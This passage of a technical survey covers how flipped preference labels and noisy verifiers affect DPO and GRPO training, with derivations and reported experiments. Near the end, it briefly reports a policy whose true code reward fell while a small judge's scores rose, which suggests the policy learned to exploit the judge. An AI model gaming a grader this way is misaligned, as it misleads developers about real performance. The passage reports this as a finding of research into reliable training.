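In the first test of robust DPO, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to complete the openings of film reviews with a positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, and they kept only pairs whose scores clearly differed. With 40% of the 10,000 training labels flipped, DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. They also applied both corrections to a separate reward model and then used reinforcement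 learning. The average reward was 0.78 without correction, 0.87 with the conservative correction and 0.94 with the robust one.

Later comparisons found smaller gains. Nishimori et al. and Luo et al. both used UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from GPT-4's ratings, and gave the corrections the true flip rate.

| Experiment | Flipped | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
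| Chowdhury and colleagues: average reward on film reviews | 40% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Nishimori and colleagues: win rate against a reference response | 40% | 55.5% | 54.4% | 55.2% |
| Luo and colleagues: win rate against DPO trained on clean labels | 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% |

Conservative DPO came last each time, as its bias would suggest. The results for robust DPO are harder to reconcile. The film-review task depends on a single property of the text, so thousands of labels measure the same property and the extra variance averages out. General helpfulness depends on many properties, with fewer labels for each. It is also uncertain whether Nishimori and colleagues tested robust DPO, because their appendix prints its loss with a plus sign in place of the minus. If their code did the same, they compared DPO with a rescaled conservative loss.

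Luo and colleagues simulated preference data with Gaussian features and flipped 10% to 40% of the labels at random. The error in DPO's estimated weights averaged 63% of the true weights' length, and robust DPO reduced this to 41%. The angle between the estimated and true weights was about 22 degrees for both methods, compared with 9 degrees for a fit to correct labels. The correction restored much of the weights' scale but did not improve their direction, which determines the ranking. The ranking was worse than with correct labels because each noisy label carried less information.

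Uncorrected training can also tolerate many random flips, because the order within each pair survives them. The early-stopping bound of Im and Li, which covers DPO and variants with a squared or hinge loss, shows how many. If the two clusters of internal representations lie on a sphere in d dimensions and are far enough apart, the error on new examples is at most

c · exp(−dγ² / [5(2 + γ)])

with high probability, where c is a constant and γ grows as the clusters tighten. This holds for all flip rates up to

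½ − O([(2 + γ)/γ] · √(log N / N)),

where N is the number of comparisons. As e approaches one half, the amount of data needed therefore again grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)².

Im and Li checked the assumption on Llama 3.1 8B with statements that express a persona. The lengths of the final-layer vectors varied by less than 1%, and their average cosine similarity to the centre of their cluster was 0.96. But in this setting the policy chooses between the same two short answers every time, so the bound does not cover the ranking of long, varied responses.

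### Unequal flip rates and the order of the responses

An annotator may reverse one kind of preference more often than the other. Nishimori and colleagues argue that with pairs this makes no difference. Let e₁ be the flip rate when the response in the first position is truly better, and e₂ the rate when the second is. If a developer swaps the two responses and reverses the label, the loss stays the same, because the reward gap changes sign along with the label. The developer can therefore imagine swapping a random half of the pairs. Afterwards the better response comes first half the time, and the average flip rate is the same in both positions:

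ē = q·e₁ + (1 − q)·e₂,

where q is the share of pairs in which the first response was originally the better one. In their example, q = 0.8, e₁ = 0 and e₂ = 0.5, which gives ē = 0.1. Symmetric losses tolerate symmetric flips without knowing the rate, so Nishimori and colleagues conclude that a reward model trained with such a loss will also tolerate unequal rates. They call the resulting version of DPO symmetric preference optimization, or SymPO. It replaces ℓ(z) with a symmetric loss such as the sigmoid loss, σ(−z).

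The argument also requires symmetric noise, meaning that every pair has the same chance of a flip, which equal averages do not guarantee. Random positions ensure it because the better response in any given pair is then equally likely to come first or second, so every pair's flip rate is (e₁ + e₂)/2. If the position depends on the response, the conclusion can fail.

Suppose the first response always comes from model G and the second from model H, with e₁ = 0 and e₂ = 0.4. For some pair, people prefer G's response 30% of the time. The dataset records G's response as preferred with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, so the pair is ranked in the wrong order. Swapping the positions after labeling does not help, because G's response is still labeled as preferred. If the annotator had seen the responses in random order, and the errors depended only on position, the recorded frequency would have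 been 0.38, which gives the right order.

The reduction therefore covers an annotator who favors whichever response comes first, as long as the developer randomizes the order, but not an annotator who favors one model. The annotator in Nishimori and colleagues' example, who always prefers GPT-4's responses, has e₁ = 0 and e₂ = 1, but their theorem requires both rates to be below one half. No loss function could correct for these errors anyway, because the labels would be the same whichever response was better.

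The second part of their argument links the order of the scores to the quality of the policy. The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty is π(y) = π₀(y)w(y), where w(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)/β) and averages 1 under π₀. If the learned reward r ranks all responses as the true reward r* does, then w is larger for better responses, and

E_π[r*] − E_π₀[r*] = Cov_π₀(r*, w) > 0.

So a reward model that ranks responses correctly is enough to improve the policy, even if the sizes of all its reward gaps are wrong. The guarantee is weak because any gain over the starting policy counts. Suppose π₀ produces two responses equally often, their true reward gap is 2.20, and β = 1. The correct reward leads to a policy that gives the better response 90% of the time. If 20% of the preferences are flipped, the logistic fit leads to a policy that gives it 74% of the time. A policy that gave it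 51% of the time would also satisfy the theorem.

Symmetric losses do preserve the ranking better. The logistic loss is minimized by gaps of particular sizes. Flips make those sizes inconsistent with one another, which is why the loss reversed A and B in the example with four responses. The average sigmoid loss is close to its minimum whenever every gap is large and has the right sign, and rewards in the correct order can satisfy this for all pairs at once. But the sigmoid loss discards information about the size of the gaps. With enough training, the gaps can become very large, and a policy trained on these rewards would concentrate on the top-ranked response unless β were high.

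The theorem also assumes a finite set of responses in which every pair has some chance of appearing in the data. If A and B are never compared, no term in the sigmoid loss favors either order. No dataset comes close to comparing all the responses that a language model can write, so in practice the ranking depends on how the reward model generalizes. A low average error offers no protection once training shifts the policy toward responses that the reward model ranks wrongly.

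Nishimori and colleagues first tested the losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. They trained a small network for 100 epochs on 10,000 pairs. With no added flips, the logistic loss ranked 89.8% of test pairs correctly and the sigmoid loss 91.2%. With 40% of labels flipped, these figures fell to 58.3% and 68.8%. In theory the logistic loss should also keep the order here, so memorization over 100 epochs probably explains much of its decline.

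With Llama 3.2 3B and 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, the difference was smaller. As the flip rate rose from 0 to 40%, the win rate against reference responses fell from 60.3% to 55.5% for DPO and from 63.3% to 60.7% for the sigmoid loss. The sigmoid loss already led by 3.0 points without added flips, more than half of its 5.2-point lead at 40%. In the published version of the work, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim performance competitive with or higher than that of earlier robust methods when noise is high. The digit and UltraFeedback experiments both used symmetric flips, so they did not test the claim about unequal rates.

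### When the flip rate depends on the pair

A single flip rate describes real preference data poorly. Pan and colleagues ran a standard tool for finding label errors on five public datasets, and it flagged between 1.4% of the labels (in PKU-SafeRLHF) and 47.8% (in SHP). The tool flags labels that contradict a model's predictions, so the higher figures probably include many honest disagreements as well as errors. Some comparisons within a dataset are also much harder than others.

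Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own flip rate. Their flipping-aware DPO uses the loss

−log[(1 − eᵢ)p + eᵢ(1 − p)],

where p = σ(z) is the policy's probability for the recorded preference and eᵢ is the flip rate of pair i. This is the forward correction with a separate rate for every example. A logistic regression predicts eᵢ from the lengths of the two responses, their log-probabilities and their implicit rewards, and training alternates between updating this regression and updating the policy.

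The losses differ most on labels that are improbable under the policy. The table shows how strongly one label pushes the margin up, assuming a flip rate of 20%.

| Loss | Policy gives the label 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Robust DPO | 1.23 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| SymPO with sigmoid loss | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

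Robust DPO gives the most weight to labels that look wrong under the current policy, and relies on the other examples to offset the harm from those that are wrong. Flipping-aware DPO and the sigmoid loss give those labels little weight, so the data can't do much to correct a policy that strongly favors the wrong response.

The same update follows from expectation-maximization, a standard algorithm for data with hidden causes, which RE-PO, another method for noisy preferences, also uses. The hidden fact is whether a label flipped. The algorithm first computes the probability that the label is right, given the current policy:

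w = (1 − eᵢ)p / [(1 − eᵢ)p + eᵢ(1 − p)].

It then trains on the recorded label with weight w and on its reverse with weight 1 − w. If the policy assigns the recorded label a probability of p = 0.1 and the flip rate is 20%, w is 0.31, so the push is w − p = 0.21, as in the table.

These methods must learn the policy and the flip rates from the same labels, and many combinations of the two fit equally well. A recorded preference of 0.74 could reflect a true preference of 0.9 with 20% flips, or one of 0.74 with no flips. Xu and colleagues prove that their loss recovers the right policy if the flip rates are right, and that the flip rates converge if the policy is right. Neither result covers the case where both start out wrong.

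In their experiments, the structure of the flips resolved the ambiguity. They generated flip probabilities with a randomly initialized logistic model of the same features and reversed every pair whose probability exceeded 0.8. They allowed flipping-aware DPO to use only the length features. With 40% of labels flipped, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way on UltraFeedback ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for DPO and 47.7% for robust DPO, which was slightly worse than guessing. On another dataset, HH_Golden, the figures were 98.8%, 58.6% and 56.8%. These results show how much a developer can gain from a good description of the errors, but they are weaker evidence about errors of an unknown form, because the flips followed the kind of rule that the method is designed to detect.

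The method cannot model one common bias, a preference for long responses. Its features, such as the two responses' average length and the size of the difference between their lengths, stay the same when the responses are swapped. It can therefore learn that annotators make more mistakes when the lengths differ greatly. But an annotator who favours long responses makes mistakes only when the shorter response is better, and the features do not record which response is shorter.

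Luo and colleagues give each comparison a reliability weight w between 0 and 1 instead of modelling the flip rate. The recorded label has probability wp + (1 − w)(1 − p), where p is its probability under DPO. A comparison with w = 1 counts as in DPO, one with w = ½ has no effect, and one with w = 0 counts as if its label were reversed. If the weights were unrestricted, almost any policy could fit the data, so a penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the policy clearly contradicts the label. Training starts from an ordinary DPO fit and then alternately updates the weights and the policy.

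Even when the true reward gap Δ is known, a single label is limited evidence of whether it was flipped. If a label is as likely to have been flipped as not, the best possible test is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp|Δ|), which is 12% for a gap of 2 and 0.7% for a gap of 5. Finding every flip among n comparisons requires gaps of about ln n. For 10,000 comparisons that is 9.2, a gap at which 99.99% of people would agree. A developer can hope to find careless errors on easy pairs, but a flipped label on a close pair looks just like an honest minority choice.

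The simulations support this. When only easy pairs (those with a gap of at least 3.5) flipped, the method flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correct labels. It did much worse when flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. With skewed features, such flips rotate the weights that DPO learns, which changes the ranking. The table gives the average angle between the estimated and true weights.

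| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to correct labels | 9° | 9° | 9° | 9° |
| DPO | 16° | 24° | 37° | 58° |
| Robust DPO | 16° | 24° | 37° | 58° |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 14° | 22° | 36° | 59° |

Correcting for the overall flip rate did not change the angle, and individual weights helped only slightly, even though Luo and colleagues tuned every method on comparisons with clean labels. They also describe a worse case, in which annotators follow a different rule from the designer's and their labels are wrong exactly where the two rules disagree. These labels fit the annotators' rule perfectly, so DPO moves towards that rule, and reliability weighting, which starts from DPO's solution, stays near it.

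Reliability weighting worked well with a language model, but apparently not because it found the flipped labels. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons and measured its win rate against DPO trained on the unflipped labels. With 30% of labels flipped at random, reliability-weighted DPO won 55.1% of the time and DPO won 34.5%. The weights flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, and at least half of the labels they flagged had not been flipped. PLC-DPO, a rival method, spread its corrections evenly over flipped and unflipped pairs and did about as well, winning 54.0% of the time. Both methods also beat DPO without added flips, winning 52.8% and 53.8% of the time. Part of the benefit may come from correcting for errors already in UltraFeedback, or from training less hard on any label that is unlikely under the policy.

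A method can check its estimated flip rates against a small set of trusted labels. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume that 5% of the labels are clean. Their method handles feedback on single responses, such as likes, and they leave pairs to future work. A network predicts a false negative rate and a false positive rate for each response, and the method uses these rates to convert each noisy label into an estimate of the true one. It then adjusts the network until the estimates agree with the clean labels of similar responses. It measures agreement by optimal transport, the lowest total cost of matching one set of examples to another. Finally, it trains the reward model using the backward correction with the predicted rates.

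Pan and colleagues simulated flips that varied from response to response and measured R², the share of the variation in true labels that the reward model explains. On HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, uncorrected training had an R² of −0.19, which is worse than giving every response the same score. A correction with one rate for all responses reached 0.10, and the full method reached 0.34. Replacing the backward correction with the forward one lowered the result to 0.23, but the forward correction had done better in the earlier tests on images, so the better choice seems to depend on the task.

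The improvement carried over to policies. Pan and colleagues trained reward models on noisy labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on the reward models' scores. The policy's safety score on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, was 0.67 with the uncorrected reward model and 0.79 with CleanRM. The best competing method, which also used the clean labels, reached 0.75.

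## Policy optimization when rewards are flipped at random

Labelling errors affect the policy through the reward model trained on them, whereas a verifier's errors affect the policy's rewards directly. In the simplest case, the noise is class-conditional, meaning that the probability of a reward being flipped depends only on its true value, and the errors are redrawn each time an answer is scored.

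### How flips shrink the update

Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability a. The observed reward averages ρ₊ + J for correct responses and ρ₊ for wrong ones, so the mean over a large group is ρ₊ + Ja. Subtracting this mean from a response's expected reward gives

ρ₊ + J r* − (ρ₊ + Ja) = J(r* − a).

The term r* − a is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give the response. The gradient is proportional to the advantages, so random flips multiply the expected gradient by J and leave its direction unchanged. With 20% false positives and 20% false negatives, the expected gradient is 60% of the correct one. El Mansouri and colleagues proved this result for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

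GRPO's division adds a second factor. With a perfect verifier, the standard deviation of the rewards is s = √(a(1 − a)). With flips it is s̃ = √(μ(1 − μ)), where μ = ρ₊ + Ja is the share of responses that the verifier accepts. The flips therefore multiply GRPO's expected gradient by

J · s/s̃.

This number is the correlation between the observed and the true reward over the policy's responses to the prompt. Unlike J, it depends on how hard the prompt is. If 20% of correct responses and 20% of incorrect ones get the wrong reward, the correlation is 0.60 for a problem the policy solves half the time, 0.41 for one it solves 10% of the time and 0.15 for one it solves 1% of the time. In the last case, only about 4% of accepted responses are correct.

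Flips also make each update less precise. GRPO always rescales the advantages to the same overall size, so when the useful part shrinks, random variation makes up more of the total. Averaging over more responses can restore the original precision, but the number of responses must grow by a factor of roughly one over the square of the factor above. For a problem solved half the time, that means 2.8 times as many responses, the same increase as in classification with 20% of labels flipped.

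Random flips may do more harm by making the gradient estimate less precise than by shrinking the expected gradient. Developers usually train with Adam, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's magnitude, so a constant factor such as J largely cancels. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) similarly points out that a smaller expected gradient does not imply a correspondingly smaller change in the policy.

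### An equation for the share of wrong responses

*Rate or Fate?* extends this reasoning from one update to a whole training run. In its simplest version, a response to a prompt is either right or wrong, and a single number z sets the probability b = σ(z) of a wrong one. An update changes z in proportion to b(1 − b) times the gap between the expected advantages of wrong and correct responses, which is −J/s̃. A change in z then changes b by a further factor of b(1 − b). With many small updates, b follows the equation

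db/dt = −η · (J/s̃) · b²(1 − b)²,

where η is the learning rate and t counts the updates.

Every quantity on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether b rises or falls. If J is positive, b falls towards 0 and the policy learns to answer correctly. If J is zero, the equation predicts no change, and only chance moves the policy. If J is negative, b rises towards 1 and the policy loses whatever ability it had.

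The full model divides correct and wrong responses into "reasoning modes", or recurring ways of solving the problem. This multiplies the speed by a positive factor that depends on how concentrated the policy is, but the sign of J still determines the direction. The model also predicts that the correct mode with the highest initial probability eventually displaces the other correct ones, so a policy can lose variety even with a perfect verifier.

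According to the paper, when J is positive, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. By the paper's rule of thumb, training with a verifier that has J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

That rule underestimates the number of steps needed late in training. With 20% errors of each kind, J is 0.6 and the rule predicts 1.7 times as many steps. Solving the equation gives 1.8 times as many to go from 20% to 80% accuracy, but 3.6 times as many to go from 20% to 99%. When a perfect verifier accepts nearly every response, the standard deviation is close to zero, and dividing by it gives the few remaining wrong responses a large weight. False negatives keep the standard deviation from falling that far, so b eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t². If a run stops early, noise can therefore appear to have lowered the highest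 accuracy the run could reach.

The claim holds only if there is no KL penalty, training lasts long enough, and the policy sometimes produces a correct response. If b starts at exactly 1, it stays there, because the policy produces no correct responses for reinforcement learning to amplify.

The equation may not predict what happens on problems that the policy almost never solves. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, only 8% of groups of eight responses contain a correct one, and false positives in the other groups reinforce wrong responses at random. *Rate or Fate?* compares the effect of small groups to genetic drift, the random change in a small population, with fluctuations proportional to one over the square root of the group size. The equation describes only the average path, so chance could still eliminate a rare correct solution.

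The equation also applies to each prompt separately. A verifier with a positive average J can have a negative J on particular prompts, for instance those with a wrong reference answer, and the policy gets worse on those prompts.

### Why a KL penalty lowers the end point

El Mansouri and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They proved that with a fixed KL penalty, noise makes the policy converge to a strictly lower accuracy, however long it trains.

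The reason is easiest to see without the division by the standard deviation. If the policy starts with accuracy a₀, the policy that maximizes the expected observed reward minus the penalty has accuracy a, where

a/(1 − a) = [a₀/(1 − a₀)] · exp(J/β).

A perfect verifier would give exp(1/β). Flips therefore have the same effect on the end point as raising the penalty from β to β/J. The table shows the final accuracy for a policy that starts at 20%.

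| KL coefficient β | Perfect verifier | J = 0.6 | J = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 45% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 83% | 40% |
| 0.1 | >99.9% | 99% | 65% |
| 0.01 | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |

For GRPO, the exponent is J/(β s̃) instead of J/β. Because s̃ changes with accuracy, El Mansouri and colleagues track accuracy from one iteration to the next. A perfect verifier would give an exponent of 1/(β s). The ratio of the noisy exponent to this one is J · s/s̃, which is always below 1, so accuracy ends up lower than it would with a perfect verifier, but still above its starting value as long as J is positive.

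The two results are consistent because they describe different objectives. Without a penalty, nothing opposes the push towards correct responses, so even a weak push eventually brings the policy to full accuracy. With a penalty, the policy stops where this push balances the pull towards its starting point, and a weaker push leaves it closer to that starting point. *Rate or Fate?* includes a version of its equation with a penalty, which also balances short of full accuracy. As β goes to zero, accuracy at the balance point approaches 100% for any positive J.

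A "strictly lower" end point can be too close to the original to measure. At β = 0.01, the formula predicts no visible difference even for J = 0.2, and DeepSeek-R1 used a coefficient ten times smaller. If an experiment with such a small penalty finds a large gap, something else probably caused most of it. But the formula assumes that the policy can adjust its accuracy on each prompt independently, which a neural network with shared parameters can't quite do.

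El Mansouri and colleagues measured large gaps when they trained small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and flipped the verdict on each response independently. The table gives the accuracy of Dr. GRPO without reward correction.

| False positives / false negatives | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| 5% / 15% | 0.8 | 71.1% | 60.1% |
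| 10% / 20% | 0.7 | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| 20% / 30% | 0.5 | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| 30% / 40% | 0.3 | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 40% / 50% | 0.1 | 48.4% | 35.0% |

Accuracy falls steadily as J falls, but J does not predict by how much. On MATH, a harder set of problems, a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 40% lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B's by only 0.2. Gupta and Joshi partly attribute this to the training setup, which had a fixed number of epochs, a KL penalty and none of the clipping that GRPO normally uses to limit each update. In a short additional test, restoring the clipping raised the accuracy of the noisy run by about 6 points. The experiments therefore measure the effect of noise under one training budget and setup, and don't show what accuracy longer training would have reached.

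### Testing the change of sign

The coding experiments in *Rate or Fate?* meet the no-penalty condition. They used GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty to train Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for two epochs (1,410 updates). The figures below are averages over five runs on 594 held-out problems, of which the untrained model solved 12.8%. The last column gives the factor J · s/s̃ for a problem with that solve rate, which is the predicted initial learning speed relative to training with a perfect verifier.

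| False positives | False negatives | J | Accuracy after training | Predicted initial speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% | 1 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | 0.52 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | 0.52 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | 0 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% | −0.07 |

Learning changed direction at J = 0, as the theory predicts. Policies improved at every positive J, barely changed at zero and collapsed when J was negative.

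The policy collapsed much faster than the equation predicts. At J = −0.1, the equation predicts a change about one fifteenth as fast as with a perfect verifier. Training with a perfect verifier raised accuracy by 8 points, so the policy should have lost roughly half a point, but it lost nearly all its ability. The paper suggests that responses grew longer as the policy got worse and ran past the length limit. The software then gave them a reward of zero even if they were on the way to a correct answer. These additional false negatives would have pushed J further below zero, and they were not random because they depended on length.

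The runs support the predicted direction much better than the predicted end point. After two epochs, the noisy runs were still well behind the clean one, and it is unclear from the paper whether they would have caught up with more training.

### Whether more computation closes the gap

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested whether enough computation makes up for a noisy verifier. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, with every combination of false positive and false negative rates from 0% to 50% in steps of 10 points. They ran each combination with 8, 16 and 32 sampled responses per prompt, for a total of 108 runs per model. Each run used one random seed and one pass through the data.

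The gap persisted. In the equation Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted to the results, each doubling of the number of responses adds 3.4 points to the larger model's final accuracy. When both error rates are 40%, the equation predicts accuracy 18 points lower than with a perfect verifier. Making up that difference would take more than five doublings, if the trend continued that far. The researchers conclude that improving the verifier is more effective than adding computation.

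This evidence is useful to a developer with a fixed budget, but it does not refute "rate, not fate". In theory, a noisy run needs more updates, and sampling more responses per prompt makes each update more precise but does not increase the number of updates. The runs also included a KL penalty, though its coefficient of 0.01 was probably too small to explain the gap.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues stopped after one epoch because the training reward had levelled off well before then. The observed reward is a poor guide to when to stop, because it rises by only J points for each point of true accuracy, where J is one minus the sum of the two error rates. With both error rates at 40%, a five-point gain in accuracy raises the reward by one point, which is easy to miss in a noisy curve. Their learning curves show that runs with many errors took considerably more steps to reach their final accuracy,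 but they did not explore this tradeoff between error rate and training time.

In additional runs with equal error rates, sampling more responses per prompt sometimes compensated for flipped verdicts. The larger model did better with 64 responses per prompt and 30% of verdicts flipped than with four responses and a perfect verifier. The same was true of the smaller model with 40% flipped. The noisy runs used 16 times as many responses per prompt as the clean runs, which had very few.

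### Whether false positives or false negatives cost more

Two verifiers in the table of coding runs have J = 0.3. The policy reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when they were all false positives. *Rate or Fate?* connects this difference to the two late rates of learning, 1/t and 1/t², but the faster rate belongs to the verifier without false negatives, which did worse. Both rates also describe a policy close to 100% accuracy, while the policies in these runs never passed 21%.

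The standard deviation of the rewards is a better explanation. On a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, the verifier with only false negatives accepts 4% of responses, all of them correct. The verifier with only false positives accepts 74%, of which about one in six is correct. In both cases, correct responses earn 0.3 more reward on average than wrong ones, but the standard deviation is 0.19 with the first verifier and 0.44 with the second. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, learning is predicted to be 2.3 times faster with the first. Without that division, the expected updates would be equal, but the second verifier's rewards would still vary more.

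On problems that the policy usually solves, false negatives instead do more damage than false positives, because they make correct responses look like the rare wrong ones. Solving the equation for three verifiers with J = 0.6 gives the following training times, as multiples of the time with a perfect verifier.

| Errors | From 5% to 50% accuracy | From 50% to 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% false positives | 2.5 | 1.4 |
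| 40% false negatives | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 20% of each | 2.3 | 2.3 |

This may help explain why Mitsuhashi and colleagues find that false negatives do more harm, the opposite of what *Rate or Fate?* reports. Their models solved far more of their problems. With a perfect verifier, the fitted accuracy is 61% to 68% for the larger model and 40% to 53% for the smaller one, depending on the number of responses.

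Their evidence for the difference is weak, however. For the larger model, the fitted equation predicts nearly equal *gains* over a perfect verifier, 8.5 points from 30% false positives alone and 7.8 points from 30% false negatives alone. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that a moderate rate of false positives may help training, but warn that single runs near that point need care. The gains could also come from using a quadratic equation, which has to fit a steep drop where both rates are high and may therefore predict values that are too high elsewhere. For the smaller model, the equation predicts a loss of 6.1 points from 30% false positives and 2.1 points from 30% false negatives, which contradicts their general conclusion but agrees with the theory for a less accurate policy.

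### Flipping whole groups and flipping single responses

Error rates also don't show whether errors occur together. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped rewards by question, so all four sampled responses to a selected question received the opposite reward. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO without a KL penalty. PPO is an older algorithm that subtracts a learned prediction of the reward instead of a group mean. With 40% of questions flipped, accuracy on the MATH-500 test set rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. With 50% flipped, the reward carries no information, and training collapsed.

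Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of single responses to be nearly harmless, only making the reward sparser and slowing convergence. For GRPO, the algebra suggests the reverse.

Take a group with rewards r₁, …, rₙ and replace each rᵢ by 1 − rᵢ. The mean m becomes 1 − m, and the standard deviation stays the same. Each advantage changes from (rᵢ − m)/std to

[(1 − rᵢ) − (1 − m)]/std = −(rᵢ − m)/std,

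so the flip reverses its sign and does nothing else. If this happens to a fraction e of groups, the expected advantage is

(1 − e)Aᵢ + e(−Aᵢ) = (1 − 2e)Aᵢ.

At e = 0.1, every response keeps 80% of its correct advantage on average, however hard the problem is.

Flipping the rewards of single responses gives the same J of 1 − 2e as flipping whole groups, but it also changes the standard deviation of the rewards within a group. In a group of 16 with one correct response, that response should have an advantage of +3.87. Flipping whole groups 10% of the time reduces this to 3.10 on average. Flipping each response independently 10% of the time reduces it to 2.28, because one or two wrong responses usually receive the reward too. The two kinds of flip reduce the advantage by about the same amount only when the policy succeeds on around half of its attempts at the problem.

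Whole-group and independent flips differ even more when all 16 responses in a group are wrong. Flipping the whole group gives every response a reward of 1, so all advantages remain zero and the policy does not change. With independent flips, 81% of such groups contain at least one false positive and produce an update that reinforces wrong responses at random.

Plesner and colleagues compared these structures in code generation. They trained on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset, with three unit tests per problem, groups of 16 and no KL penalty. The reward was the share of tests passed. They tried four ways of flipping test results, each with a 10% probability: flipping all results in a group together, one test's results across the whole group, all results of one response, or each result separately. The table shows the reward on 90 held-out problems after training, calculated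 from correct test results.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing flipped | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| The whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests of one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors shared by the whole group did the least harm for both models, which is consistent with the algebra. But the differences are only a few points, and most of the noisy settings were run just once or twice.

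Plesner and colleagues studied whole-group flips with Qwen3 8B in more detail, using three to six runs at each rate. The average reward late in training was 0.890 without flips, 0.884 with 20% of groups flipped, 0.870 with 30% and 0.806 with 40%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between 20% flips and no flips runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 50%, the reward fell to 0.355 and varied widely between runs.

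The flips did not affect the −0.25 penalty for responses without a code block, which made learning easier because the policy could always learn to produce code in the right format. Some early responses reached their length limit before giving an answer, so part of the measured improvement may come from responses finishing within the limit. The algebra also no longer holds exactly once an update has moved the policy far enough for clipping to take effect, because reversing an advantage then does not exactly reverse its contribution.

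Experiments with whole-group errors also cannot show whether false positives or false negatives are worse. Plesner and colleagues tested a grid of unequal false-positive and false-negative rates. For each group, one random draw decided whether to reject every correct result, and an independent draw decided whether to accept every wrong one. If both happen, the advantages change sign. If only one happens, all the rewards become equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the probability of each outcome, so any difference between the swapped runs comes from chance or from small effects of the format penalty.

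The robustness that Lv and colleagues found also depends on what the policy has left to learn. In another experiment, they rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using phrases such as "we know that" and "first, I need to", without checking any answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.2%, before the responses became too long to finish. Most of the improvement from 5% therefore required no information about which answers were correct, so even frequent verifier errors could do little harm. Llama-3.1-8B, which started with weaker reasoning, tolerated noise poorly. According to Gupta and Joshi, it collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

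To test errors made by a model rather than random flips, Lv and colleagues trained policies on general questions with learned reward models of different accuracy. The policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model won by a net 4% of comparisons against the one trained with a 75% accurate model, and by a net 25% against the one trained with a 65% accurate model. The least accurate model also gave scores that varied much less, so its error rate may not be the only reason for the larger gap.

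Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best reward on correct tests was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the reward peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of the passing results. The decline is consistent with the policy learning to write code that the smaller judge wrongly accepted, but one run per judge is not enough to establish this.

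## Correcting rewards with known error rates

Class-conditional errors multiply the expected update by J. A developer who knows the error rates can try to undo this scaling by adjusting the rewards. This method is the backward correction from classification, applied to the reward instead of the loss.

### A surrogate reward from a confusion matrix

Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, applied the correction to agents that play games. They assume that the reward takes one of M values and that the chance of observing each value depends only on the true one. A confusion matrix C holds these probabilities, with the chance of observing value k when the true value is j in row j and column k. If R lists the M true values, the agent trains on the surrogate values

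R̂ = C⁻¹R,

which average to the true reward over the errors.

Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, still converges to the optimal values with these rewards. Their upper bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/det(C)². With two reward values, det(C) equals J, so the factor is 1/J², as in classification.

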